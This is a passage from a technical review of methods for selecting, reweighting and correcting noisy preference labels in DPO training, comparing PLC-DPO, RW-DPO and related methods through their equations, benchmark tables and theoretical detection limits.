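The SDPO baseline is probably a different method from Selective DPO. The paper's appendix describes SDPO as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, while Selective DPO ranks pairs by their average held-out loss under six DPO models and doesn't use reward-model uncertainty. The code could still differ from the appendix.

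The share of data kept would be a problem even if the ranking were right. Every selection method in the comparison kept 10%, while Selective DPO kept 50% of UltraFeedback. Gao and colleagues report that very low shares work less well because they leave only the simplest pairs.

### What could reconcile the two rules

The sign of the gap may explain part of the conflict. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs where a reward model's gap was large and the policy's own gap was small. In one example, the reward model favored an incorrect answer by 6.2, while the policy favored the correct one by 5.5. With signed gaps, this pair scored 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, so it looked extremely valuable. With absolute gaps, it scored 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Among the top-scoring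 tenth of pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the labels notably more often when the researchers used absolute gaps.

They also found that keeping the 40% of pairs with the smallest absolute policy gaps worked better than keeping a random 40%. Selecting hard pairs can therefore help when "hard" means that the model is undecided. Qi and colleagues did not report the same comparison for their rule.

Selecting pairs with a different model from the one being trained seems to matter too little to reverse the advice. Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model using a ranking from a 3-billion-parameter model, and it did only slightly worse than with its own ranking. Qi and colleagues tried selectors from three model families on Skywork and got RewardBench scores between 0.749 and 0.759. The lowest score came from selecting with Gemma-2-2B, the same model they trained.

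Whether the selector is a held-out model or an outside one could matter more. A low gap from a held-out model means the label goes against the dataset's own patterns. An outside model has learned from other data, so a low gap may mean the label contains something new. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Less is More* that implicit gaps on UltraFeedback correlated only weakly with the gaps of a separate reward model, so two plausible selectors can choose very different pairs.

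This might help explain a result from Qi and colleagues on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, which appear to be the HH-RLHF data. A reward model trained on the tenth of pairs with the smallest gaps scored 0.705 on RewardBench, almost as high as the 0.711 for all the data. The Fudan group's reward models scored below chance when trained on the lowest two tenths of its own ranking. The two groups used different selectors, but the Fudan group also used a different test, which measured agreement with labels from the same dataset. Neither study applied both kinds of selector to the same pairs.

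The share of data kept does not explain the conflict. Deng and colleagues also keep 10% of UltraFeedback, but they choose pairs with large gaps, combining a reward model's gap with the implicit gap of a small DPO model. They report gains of 3 to 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 over training on the full dataset. Two opposite ways of choosing 10% of the data can thus both seem to beat training on all of it, which again suggests that much of UltraFeedback is redundant.

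The data source does not fully explain the conflict either, because both rules have been tested on UltraFeedback. The conflict there is milder than the two papers suggest. Training on the tenth of pairs with the smallest gaps matched training on all the data in length-controlled win rate and beat it by 2.7 points in raw win rate. Pang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on this dataset, using DPO to train Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels. The pairs with the largest rating gaps worked best and those with the smallest worked worst. This supports dropping hard pairs, but the ratings came from language models, and the experiment did not include pairs whose ratings contradicted the label.

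They also found that the training loss matters. When two responses are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, including the chosen one. Pang and colleagues therefore trained the model to imitate the chosen responses in the 7,387 closest pairs, which gave a higher length-controlled win rate than discarding those pairs. A reward model does not generate text, so it cannot have this problem. That might make hard pairs safer for reward models, but it cannot explain the gains that Qi and colleagues found with DPO.

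The studies also used different evaluators. Gao and colleagues used ArmoRM for their analysis and GPT-4 Turbo for their main AlpacaEval results, while Qi and colleagues used GPT-4o. A judge with preferences similar to a selector's could favor models trained on the pairs the selector chose, but neither group scored the other's models. The replication with GPT-4.1 shows that Selective DPO's length-controlled gains are fragile, but not that keeping the hardest pairs works better.

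Another possibility is that both ends of the ranking are poor training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measured each UltraFeedback pair's influence, meaning how closely its gradient matches the average gradient on a validation set. They divided the pairs into thirds and continued training two small models on each:

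- **Lowest influence:** the loss on test pairs rose and the average test gap fell below zero.
- **Middle influence:** the test loss fell steadily and the test gap grew.
- **Highest influence:** the test loss fell at first and then rose, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

Influence is slow to compute, but it correlates with the implicit reward gap (about 0.67 for one model). Zhang and colleagues therefore kept pairs in the middle range of both the implicit gap and a second measure, the change in loss after training on the validation set. For Llama-3.1-8B, this kept 64% of the data. The model trained on these pairs beat the model from before preference training 84.0% of the time on UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 77.6% when trained on all the data and 74.8% when trained on a random 64%. Training on only the discarded pairs gave a win rate of 64.3%.

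These results agree with Gao and colleagues that the lowest gaps can do harm, and with Qi and colleagues that the largest gaps are not the most useful. They also fit the poor SHP result at 5%. A direct test would train the same model on equal shares from the bottom, middle and top of one ranking, once with held-out models and once with an outside selector. People would also check a sample of the labels in each part. None of these studies did that, so a developer choosing between the two rules still has to try both on their own model and data.

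## Correcting labels from the policy's own scores during training

The selection methods of Gao and Qi score a dataset with models that have finished training. DPO computes an implicit reward gap for every pair in every batch, so a developer can also estimate preference strength from the policy as it trains, with almost no extra computation. But the estimate then comes from a partly trained model that is learning from the same labels it is being used to check.

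### Margins from the current policy

Two methods from 2025 use the policy's gap to set each pair's margin, but in opposite directions. Both build on SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. SimPO defines the reward as β times the average log-probability per token and uses the same fixed margin for every pair.

In γ-PO, a pair's margin rises with its gap along a roughly sigmoid curve. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, choose the margins that minimize the loss plus a penalty for making them uneven. The margins must average to the original fixed value, so lowering one raises others. Lowering a margin reduces the loss most where the gap is small, so those pairs get the smallest margins.

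γ-PO aims to learn less from ambiguous or mislabeled pairs, but its margins always stay positive, which limits the protection. At a score gap of −3, halving a margin of 1 only reduces the push toward the label from 0.98 to 0.97. Consistent with this, γ-PO's gain over SimPO was no larger on noisy data. With 20% of labels flipped, it raised Mistral-7B's average score on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard from 23.1 to 24.7, compared with 26.9 to 29.0 with the original labels.

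Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) argue in *AMaPO* that training should push hardest on the pairs the policy ranks wrongly. Their margin is zero for pairs at or above the batch's mean gap μ. For a pair k standard deviations below the mean, it is βe^(kμ), and β works best at about 3. The margin therefore jumps at the mean. If μ is 1, a pair with a gap of 1.01 gets a push of 0.27 and a pair with a gap of 0.99 gets 0.88. A pair with a gap of −3 would get a push of 0.95 even without a margin, so the push changes most for pairs that the policy ranks correctly but by less than the average gap. If μ is negative, the formula gives margins to the above-average pairs instead.

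With a base Llama-3-8B model, AMaPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 22.0% for SimPO. With the instruction-tuned version, AMaPO scored 46.1%, and a simpler variant without the adaptive scaling scored 47.2%. AMaPO and γ-PO both beat SimPO in their own papers' tests, although they treat small gaps in opposite ways. AMaPO looks riskier on noisy data, because wrong labels tend to have low gaps and AMaPO pushes the policy harder to fit those labels.

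### A learned weighting function

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (July 2026) gives each pair the weight σ(ad + b), where d is the policy's implicit gap. A small network learns to set a and b from the gap and the sum of the two responses' implicit rewards. Training starts with a = 1 and b = 0, so the weight is initially σ(d). At a gap of −3, this weight cuts the push toward the label from 0.95 to 0.05.

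Every ten steps, the method makes a trial update to the policy using the current weights. It then tests the updated policy on prompts machine-translated into Chinese and back into English, with the responses unchanged. The test uses no human labels; the target is the policy's own preference on the original prompt, provided it assigned at least 60% to one response. The method then adjusts the weighting network so that the next update will bring the policy's preferences on the two versions of the prompt closer together.

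The learned weight rises almost steadily with the gap, much like the σ(d) it started from. The sum of the rewards mainly adjusts the slope and the threshold. On Reddit summaries with 20% of labels flipped at random, the average weight was 0.72 for intact pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. On HH-RLHF with 40% flipped, the weights barely separated the two groups, averaging 0.52 for intact pairs and 0.50 for flipped ones.

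Learning the function instead of fixing the weight at σ(d) raised the net win rate against DPO by 13 points on summaries with 40% of labels flipped and by 11 points on HH-RLHF with 30% flipped. In the other four settings, the difference was at most 4 points.

The translation test measures whether the policy is consistent, not whether it is right. In a separate check, a policy trained on the original HH-RLHF labels kept the same preference after translation in 97.2% of its confident cases, but agreed with the recorded label in only 75.6% of them. Some of those labels are surely wrong, but a policy that always preferred the longer response would also pass the translation test.

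### One training step of PLC-DPO

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, go beyond weighting and let the policy reverse labels during training. A related method, *RE-PO*, estimates the probability that each label is correct and reweights the pair accordingly. PLC-DPO, short for "posterior label correction", adds a third possibility, that neither response is clearly better. Each training step has five parts:

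1. **Compute the gap.** The method calculates the implicit reward gap d for each of the 64 pairs in the batch, as DPO does.

2. **Standardize it.** It subtracts a running mean and divides by a running standard deviation, which gives z. Each new batch contributes 2% to the running mean and variance.

3. **Turn z into shares.** It gives the pair three scores:

   clean: log p_clean + z/0.55

   flipped: log p_flip − z/0.55

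   tie: log p_tie − |z|/1.15

   The p terms are fixed starting weights. A softmax then converts the scores into shares q_clean, q_flip and q_tie that add up to one.

4. **Mix three losses.** The corrected loss is

   L_mix = −q_clean log σ(d) − q_flip log σ(−d) + q_tie log(1 + e^|d|).

5. **Blend with ordinary DPO.** The final loss is (1 − w)L_DPO + wL_mix, where

   w = s × [(q_max − 1/3)/(2/3)]^0.8.

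Here q_max is the largest share and s is the overall correction strength. If the three shares are equal, w is zero and the pair gets the ordinary DPO loss.

The method blocks gradients through the shares, so the update treats them as constants. Otherwise the policy could lower its loss by changing z to shift weight toward whichever loss was smallest, instead of learning the preference. Blocking the gradients prevents this only within a single step, because the updated policy sets the shares for the next batch.

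The correction strength s is zero for the first 7% of training (roughly the first 4,000 pairs on UltraFeedback) and then rises to at most 0.85. All implicit gaps start at zero, so early differences between them are weak evidence of whether a label is correct.

The tie loss equals the flip loss when the gap is positive and the clean loss when the gap is negative, so it always pushes the gap toward zero. The complete PLC-DPO loss is therefore equivalent to a loss with a soft label that changes from pair to pair.

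### A pair with a standardized gap of −2

Suppose z is −2 and the three starting weights are equal. The scores are then −3.64 for clean, 3.64 for flipped and −1.74 for tie, which give shares of 0.1%, 99.5% and 0.5%. The paper does not report the starting weights it used, but they matter little when z is this far from the average. Weights that favored clean labels ten to one would still give a flip share of about 99%.

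With these settings, PLC-DPO never reverses a label completely. At full strength, w is 0.84, and the remaining 16% of the loss is ordinary DPO. The pair therefore trains much as if it had a soft label of 0.16, and its gap would settle at about −1.66.

The same z can describe two very different situations:

| | Policy disagrees with the label | Policy agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Running mean of the gaps | 0 | 1.5 |
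| Running standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| This pair's gap | −1 | 0.5 |
| Standardized gap z | −2 | −2 |
| Push under ordinary DPO | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Push under PLC-DPO | −0.11 | −0.47 |

In the right-hand column, the policy gives the chosen response a 62% chance of being better, but PLC-DPO still trains the policy to prefer the rejected one. The push against the label is stronger than in the left-hand column because the gap is larger. Subtracting the mean makes any below-average gap count as evidence of a flip. Since DPO raises most gaps as it trains, the mean will usually be positive, and even a dataset with no wrong labels has pairs well below it.

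One reason to compare pairs with the average is that a test based on the sign alone would miss the many wrong labels that had a positive gap in the DPO run Song and colleagues tracked. But correct labels on nearly equal responses also have below-average gaps, and z does not separate these from wrong labels.

PLC-DPO has one advantage over the Fudan ensemble because Cho and colleagues train for a single pass. The policy scores each pair before training on its label, so it cannot have memorized that label. Any error in the score must come from the model's earlier training or from other pairs.

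### Results against DPO

Cho and colleagues trained models on four preference datasets and compared their answers with those of a DPO model trained on the same data. The results cover 57 combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark, which they call cells. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, chose the better answer. The table gives average win rates against DPO, in percent:

| Training data (number of cells) | PLC-DPO | rDPO | ROPO | γ-PO | RE-PO |
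|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (21) | 60.7 | 45.4 | 59.6 | 49.6 | 48.0 |
| HH-Golden (15) | 74.3 | 78.9 | 39.0 | 51.2 | 50.4 |
| Nectar (14) | 50.6 | 49.2 | 34.6 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| ORPO-mix (7) | 50.2 | 48.1 | 48.9 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
| All 57 cells | 60.5 | 55.5 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 49.2 |

PLC-DPO has the best overall average, five points ahead of rDPO, which came second. For rDPO, the paper cites a version of DPO that penalizes length rather than the noise-robust loss of the same name, so it is unclear which of the two methods the rDPO result is for.

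The average combines very different results across datasets. On Nectar and ORPO-mix, PLC-DPO does no better than DPO. On UltraFeedback, it is only one point ahead of ROPO. Its largest gain is on HH-Golden, where rDPO does even better.

PLC-DPO's strong results on HH-Golden are surprising for a label-correction method. The dataset's creators replaced the preferred responses in HH-RLHF with better ones, so few of its labels should be wrong. In one setting, PLC-DPO beat DPO on 99.4% of prompts and rDPO beat DPO on 98.9%, which suggests that the DPO model had deteriorated badly. PLC-DPO probably helped there because its soft labels limit the score gaps between preferred and rejected responses, whether or not the original labels are right.

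PLC-DPO scored below 50% in eight of the 57 cells, all with Qwen2.5-7B, four on Nectar and four on ORPO-mix. The lowest score was 41.2%, on the 80 prompts of MT-Bench, and the others were between 47% and 50%. Any one of these results could be due to chance. The loss was clearer for a smaller Qwen model outside the 57 cells, which was trained on UltraFeedback and won 45.8% of comparisons on 805 HH-RLHF prompts.

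The gains also depend on the judge. On the 80 Vicuna prompts, PLC-DPO's win rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 76.9% with the Skywork model as judge and 61.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 200 prompts from AlpacaEval 2, with Claude as judge, the win rates were 56.8% for PLC-DPO and 56.5% for ROPO, effectively a tie.

PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO grows when many labels are wrong. When Cho and colleagues randomly flipped 30% of the labels in Nectar and ORPO-mix, PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from about 50% to 72.3% and 69.5%, respectively. ROPO, which filters and down-weights pairs but doesn't reverse any, reached 69.3% and 68.7%, so much of the gain doesn't require reversing pairs.

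They tested the small Qwen model with each part of the method removed in turn, on four benchmarks where the trends were clearest. The full method averaged 59.0%. The average fell to 51.6% without the flip option, 57.6% without the tie option, and 57.5% without the running standardization. Reversing labels therefore provides most of the benefit, at least on these benchmarks.

### Ties and human disagreement

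If the tie share works as intended, it should be higher on pairs where people disagree. Cho and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair, without training on it first:

| Human judgments | Pairs | Average tie share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agreed | 4,413 | 0.081 |
| Opinions were split | 4,774 | 0.090 |
| Most often called a tie | 1,274 | 0.100 |

The order is right, and with this many pairs the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are tiny. For pairs that people most often called a tie, PLC-DPO still assigned 90% of its share to one response being better.

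In one test, the researchers replaced some UltraFeedback pairs with artificial ties, which are pairs of equally rated responses in random order. Under a policy trained on the original data, the average tie share was 0.094 for the artificial ties and 0.084 for other pairs. The flip share differed much more, at 0.194 for the artificial ties and 0.127 for other pairs. Centering would produce this pattern because two equal responses should have a gap near zero, which is below the positive average, so PLC-DPO counts many of them as flips.

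This may do little harm, because reversing the arbitrary order of two equal responses is no worse than keeping it. When artificial ties made up 30% of the training data, PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO was 68.5%, up from 58.3% without them. The method seems to handle ties mostly by keeping their score gaps small, and only rarely by identifying them as ties.

### Checks for self-confirmation

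Cho and colleagues ran four checks for a loop in which the policy learns a wrong preference and then strengthens it by reversing correct labels.

**Random flips.** They flipped 20% of the UltraFeedback labels at random and measured how well the flip share identified them. The AUROC was 0.731, so a randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher flip share than a randomly chosen unmodified pair 73.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The flip share averaged 0.473 on the flipped pairs and 0.197 on the rest. If the policy had just learned the wrong labels, or reversed labels arbitrarily, the AUROC would have been near 0.5. But the AUROC does not measure what fraction of the reversed labels were wrong, which also depends on how common wrong labels are.

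Another test compared the flip share with the judgments of an outside reward model on 8,000 held-out pairs with their original labels. The reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, and the flip share predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.779. The flip share was also higher where the reward model disagreed more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.56. This test would reveal if the policy had drifted into preferences of its own, but not if it shared a preference with the reward model. The reward model is Skywork-Reward-V2, which also judged the main win rates, so the two results are not independent evidence. If it favors a certain style and PLC-DPO reverses labels that go against that style, both results improve.

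On the data with 20% random flips, extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training barely changed the AUROC, at 0.734, and raised the average win rate on three benchmarks from 71.0% to 73.6%. If the policy's earliest mistakes were reinforcing themselves, a longer warm-up should have improved detection noticeably, so this result is good evidence against that kind of loop. It does not cover wrong preferences that the policy is still learning after 30% of training.

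The first 20% of training accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction weight. The average weight in that period was 0.026, compared with 0.286 over the whole run. This limits the direct damage from early mistakes, but it mostly confirms that the warm-up schedule worked as designed. The policy still learns from uncorrected labels during that period, and what it learns determines which labels it reverses later.

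A further experiment in the paper is less encouraging. Instead of flipping labels at random across the dataset, the researchers flipped the labels of what they call hard pairs:

| Labels flipped | Average flip share, flipped pairs | Average flip share, other pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.074 | 0.275 | 0.293 |
| 10% | 0.179 | 0.354 | 0.368 |
| 20% | 0.401 | 0.421 | 0.493 |
| 30% | 0.554 | 0.434 | 0.592 |

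They emphasize that the overall flip share rises from 0.265 to 0.470 as they corrupt more labels. But with 5% and 10% of labels corrupted, PLC-DPO flipped a smaller share of the corrupted pairs than of the others, so most of its flips reversed labels that had not been corrupted. At 20%, detection was no better than chance, although it reached an AUROC of 0.731 when the same share of labels was flipped at random. One likely explanation is that the policy tends to prefer the rejected response on hard pairs. Corrupting such a pair's label makes it match the policy's mistake, so the new label looks especially trustworthy.

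Systematic label error could have the same effect. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may be a poor guide when the policy and its reference model share systematic errors. The policy can also learn errors from the labels during training. If most labels wrongly favored longer answers, for example, all four checks could still give good results. Random flips would stand out against the learned pattern, the outside reward model might also prefer longer answers, and a longer warm-up would give the policy more time to learn the error before it started correcting labels.

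## What one label can reveal about whether it is wrong

When Cho and colleagues flipped a fifth of the labels at random, PLC-DPO's flip share ranked a flipped pair above an unmodified one 73% of the time. A better policy might raise that figure, but a single label carries too little information for any method to be right every time. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) calculate this limit in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* and propose a correction method, RW-DPO, that leaves most labels alone and acts only on those the policy contradicts.

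### A reliability for every label

RW-DPO gives each label a reliability w between 0 and 1 and estimates it along with the policy. The probability of the label that the annotator recorded is

P = 1/2 + (w − 1/2)m, with m = 2σ(d) − 1,

where d is the implicit reward gap. The agreement m runs from −1, when the policy is sure that the label is wrong, to 1, when it is sure that the label is right. At w = 1 the probability is σ(d), and training on the pair is ordinary DPO. At w = 0 it is σ(−d), which amounts to a label flip. At w = 1/2 it is one half whatever the gap, so the pair has no effect. Reliability therefore differs from a pair weight, where zero drops the pair.

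A reliability also differs from a soft label. At a gap of −3, the push toward the label is 0.95 under the plain loss, 0.75 with a soft label of 0.8, and 0.12 with a reliability of 0.8. The last is so small because the formula counts strong disagreement with the label as evidence that the label is reversed.

If w could take any value for each pair at no penalty, the model could fit any dataset. A policy that ranked every pair backwards, with every w at 0, would fit as well as a good policy with every w at 1. Luo and colleagues therefore add a penalty on −log w, which is zero when w = 1. The penalty rises steeply as w first drops below 1, so w stays at exactly 1 unless the evidence against the label is strong enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty then levels off, and lowering w below a saturation point w_sat adds nothing to it, so the penalty for fully reversing a label is finite.

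The slope of the penalty at the current w is

s = λ(1 − log w / log w_sat), with λ = e^c − 1,

or zero once w falls to w_sat. The cut c sets how strongly the policy must contradict a label before w starts to fall. The update for w has three cases:

- If m ≥ 0, w returns to 1.
- If m < 0 and s > 0, w becomes s(1 − m) / [2|m|(1 + s)], or 1 if that is smaller.
- If m < 0 and s = 0, w becomes 0.

A lower w reduces the slope, which can lower w again at the next update. The table shows the values that repeated updates converge to under two settings. Luo and colleagues used the first setting to reverse labels in simulations and the second to train a language model.

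| Rescaled gap | c = 1, w_sat = 0.3 | c = 0.85, w_sat = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.64 |
| −5 | 0 | 0.55 |

With the second setting, w never falls below 0.54, so RW-DPO can mute a label but not reverse it.

The table uses rescaled gaps because a policy's raw gaps grow as it trains, and giving less weight to the labels it contradicts makes them grow faster. A fixed threshold on raw gaps would therefore flag more and more pairs. RW-DPO divides each gap by 1.4826 times the gaps' median distance from their median, a measure of spread that extreme gaps barely affect.

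Unlike PLC-DPO, RW-DPO does not subtract the running mean before rescaling, so a negative value always means that the policy disagrees with the label. In the earlier example, with a gap of 0.5 and a running mean of 1.5, PLC-DPO trains against the label and RW-DPO uses it at full weight. But RW-DPO cannot catch a wrong label that the policy agrees with, and the policy agreed with 41% of the wrong labels in the DPO run that Song and colleagues tracked.

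### The detection limit

Suppose we know the true reward gap d for a pair, and the annotator's label is equally likely to be intact or reversed. The best guess is that the label is reversed if it goes against the true preference and intact otherwise. This guess fails when the annotator's original choice went against the true preference, which under the Bradley-Terry model happens with probability

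1 / (1 + e^|d|).

No method can do better from one label. The table applies the formula to single labels and to a dataset of 150,000 pairs, about the size of the HH-RLHF training set, in which every pair has the same gap.

| Size of the true gap | Chance of misjudging one label | Expected mistakes in 150,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 56,600 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 17,900 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1,000 |
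| 12 | 0.000006 | 1 |

For large gaps, the expected number of mistakes in n pairs is about n e^(−|d|), which falls below one only when |d| exceeds log n. Finding every flip therefore requires gaps that grow with log n. Luo and colleagues prove that the best test finds every flip, with probability approaching one, if all gaps exceed log n by some fixed percentage. They also prove that if a fixed share of pairs have gaps below some constant, any method's chance of finding every flip falls to zero as the dataset grows.

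The necessary gap grows by only 0.69 each time the dataset doubles, but it starts very high. At a gap of 12, only about one person in 160,000 would prefer the other response, while the highest average gap among the Fudan group's twenty groups of pairs was only about 4. A developer therefore can't realistically find every flip and has to settle for being right often enough.

Assuming that a label is as likely to be reversed as intact also makes reversals look easier to justify than they are. If only 20% of labels are reversed, a label that goes against a known gap of 0.5 has a 29% chance of having been reversed. The chance is 65% at a gap of 2 and 97% at a gap of 5. For a reversal rate ρ, such a label is more likely reversed than intact only when the gap exceeds log[(1 − ρ)/ρ], which is 1.39 for a rate of 20% and 2.94 for 5%. Below that gap, the best guess is that a label is intact even if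 it goes against the gap.

All these figures hold only if we know the true gap. In practice the policy estimates it, often from the same labels, so the real error rates are higher.

### Why close pairs hide their errors

Annotators probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where a single label gives the least evidence of whether it is wrong. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) simulate annotators who are less reliable when the true preference is unclear, and describe this as typical human behaviour. Chittepu and colleagues test the same pattern and consider it more realistic than flipping labels at a uniform rate.

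Some methods for detecting wrong labels assume that the true preference model would give a flipped label almost no probability. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) uses this assumption to estimate which labels are wrong, and how many, without any clean data. The assumption is reasonable at a gap of 5, where a flipped label has a probability of 0.007, but not at a gap of 0.5, where the probability is 0.38.

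Wrong labels on close pairs do little harm to the ranking, because the two responses are nearly equal, but they do more harm to estimates of preference strength. Luo and colleagues point out that nearly everyone agrees on clear-cut pairs, so labels on those pairs show which response people prefer but give little information about how strong preferences are overall. That information comes from how often people disagree on close pairs. If annotators reverse 20% of their labels on pairs with a true gap of 0.5, the gap that best fits the labels is 0.30. With one label per pair, nobody can tell these reversals from genuine disagreement, so every estimate of overall preference strength is biased.

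Estimating the share of wrong labels in a whole dataset is easier than finding them, if the errors are random. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) assumes that every label has the same probability ε of being reversed. If the reward model gives a label probability p, the probability of recording it is ε + (1 − 2ε)p. The data can determine ε only if it is below one half, because a higher rate combined with the opposite preferences would fit equally well. The study estimates ε on pairs held out from training, because estimates from the training pairs are too low.

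Identifying how reliable each label is takes more than one label per item. According to *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023), earlier work put the minimum at three informative labels.

### What the consistency result assumes

Luo and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, RW-DPO recovers the direction of the true preferences and identifies which labels were flipped on sufficiently clear pairs. They model the reward gap as a weighted sum of features, and the direction is the relative size of those weights. This direction determines how the model ranks every pair, but not the overall scale of the gaps.

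The closest earlier guarantee comes from Bukharin and colleagues. Their method adds an adjustable shift to each pair's gap and penalizes its size, which in effect caps the push from any one pair. The guarantee holds only if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, if wrong labels grew with the square root of the dataset, collecting four times as many pairs would have to halve the error rate. More data from the same annotators would not normally do that. Luo and colleagues' result allows a fixed share of wrong labels, which is a real advance, but it has demanding assumptions of its own:

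- **Features:** the true gap is a weighted sum of a fixed number of features.
- **Strength:** preferences become stronger as the dataset grows, faster than log n, so that close pairs become a vanishing share.
- **Labels:** each label is either intact or fully reversed, with no ties or partly reliable labels.
- **Cut:** the cut c shrinks toward zero.
- **Starting fit:** the model that first judges the labels already points in nearly the right direction.

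The last assumption matters most. RW-DPO starts from an ordinary DPO fit, and Luo and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that this fit points the right way when flips are random and the features are symmetric. Systematic label error can make this assumption false even when most labels are right.

In the counterexample, annotators reverse exactly those labels on which the true preference and a particular wrong preference disagree. If the features are equally spread in all directions and the two preferences are 36 degrees apart, only 20% of the labels are reversed. When preferences are strong, nearly every recorded label then agrees with the wrong preference. DPO learns that preference, and almost no labels contradict it, so RW-DPO still rates nearly all of them as fully reliable.

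A better update could not fix this, because the data would look the same if the wrong preference were the true one. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for classification in general. It finds that when errors can depend on the features, learning from noisy labels is impossible without clean examples or strong assumptions. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) relies on assumptions. It models the probability of a flip from the content of the pair, which helps only if the model describes annotators' mistakes correctly.

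The theorem also covers only a fixed number of passes. Its bound on the error in direction grows by a factor of at least 3.4 with each pass, so the theorem does not show that further passes help. An extension covers the first setting in the table of reliabilities, but none of the guarantees applies to the language-model setting.

### Simulations with known flips

The simulations follow the same weighted-sum model, with 2,000 or 8,000 pairs and 10 or 50 features. Luo and colleagues ran each setting 100 times and tuned every method on clean validation labels, which a developer would rarely have.

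With random flips of 10% to 40%, the average error in the estimated feature weights was 63% of their true size for DPO, 39% for PLC-DPO and 38% for RW-DPO. Training on the correct labels reduced the error to 16%. The error in the weights' direction was about 22 degrees for all three methods (0.383 radians for DPO, 0.377 for PLC-DPO and 0.378 for RW-DPO). Random flips make preferences look weaker without changing which features matter, so correcting them mainly restores preference strength. When no labels were flipped, the error in the weights was 18% for RW-DPO and 25% for PLC-DPO, so RW-DPO distorts the estimates less when the labels are clean.

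In a second design, a label flip became more likely as an irrelevant feature increased. These flips did not bias the direction DPO learned when the features followed a symmetric bell curve, but they did when the features were skewed.

To see why, suppose people care only about accuracy, and labels are more likely to be flipped when the first response is longer. With symmetric features, the first response is truly better in half of the flipped pairs, so the flips take as many wins away from long responses as they give them, and the effects cancel. With skewed features, one kind of flip outnumbers the other, and the imbalance looks like a preference about length. *Estimation of the Directions for Unknown Parameters in Semiparametric Models* (2023) proves a related result for labels that depend on the features only through the true gap. If the features have an elliptical distribution, such as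 the bell curve, a simple average of the labelled features points in the right direction once it is adjusted for the features' variances and correlations.

The table gives the error in direction for skewed features, converted to degrees. An error of 90 degrees would mean that the estimate was unrelated to the true preference.

| Share of labels flipped | DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
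| 10% | 15.9° | 14.6° | 13.9° | 8.8° |
| 20% | 24.3° | 22.6° | 21.5° | 8.8° |
| 30% | 37.0° | 36.3° | 35.8° | 8.8° |
| 40% | 58.2° | 58.8° | 58.6° | 8.8° |

RW-DPO's advantage over DPO is small at every rate and disappears at 40%, where no method recovers the direction. At that rate, the starting fit is so inaccurate that many of the labels it contradicts are presumably correct.

Even this design is milder than a typical length bias. People drawn to long answers err only in favor of length, like the hurried annotators in the earlier example. Their errors therefore bias the direction even when the features are symmetric, much as in the 36-degree example.

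The third design makes flipped labels easiest to detect. Luo and colleagues flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, all on pairs whose true gap exceeded a threshold, as if annotators had clicked the wrong button on easy questions. In the table, precision is the share of flagged labels that had been flipped.

| Smallest true gap among flipped pairs | RW-DPO: flips found | RW-DPO: precision | PLC-DPO: flips found | PLC-DPO: precision |
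|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 83% | 95% | 30% |
| 2.5 | 87% | 87% | 98% | 32% |
| 3.5 | 95% | 91% | 99% | 35% |
| 4.5 | 98% | 94% | 100% | 37% |

RW-DPO finds fewer flipped labels than PLC-DPO, but a much larger share of the pairs it flags are actually flipped. At a threshold of 3.5 it flagged 0.8% of the clean pairs, while PLC-DPO flagged 15%. Much of PLC-DPO's low precision probably comes from subtracting the mean, which makes correct labels on close pairs look like flips.

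The comparison is somewhat uneven because PLC-DPO never makes a yes-or-no decision, so Luo and colleagues counted a pair as flagged if its flip share was the largest of the three. A simpler method that drops the worst-fitting pairs did about as well as RW-DPO, finding 94% of the flips with 95% precision at the same threshold.

In this test, most of RW-DPO's flags only lowered a label's reliability. With the setting that allows reversal, it reversed 27% of the flipped labels at the lowest threshold and 85% at the highest, and 98% to 99% of its reversals were correct. This fits the detection limit, because a method can reverse labels accurately by restricting itself to clear-cut pairs, but then it misses most flips among the other pairs.

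### The language-model test

To test RW-DPO on a language model, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model that Cho and colleagues also used as a judge, compared each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO model trained on unflipped labels. The table gives win rates after two passes through the data, averaged over three runs. A win rate of 50% means a model did as well as the one trained on unflipped labels.

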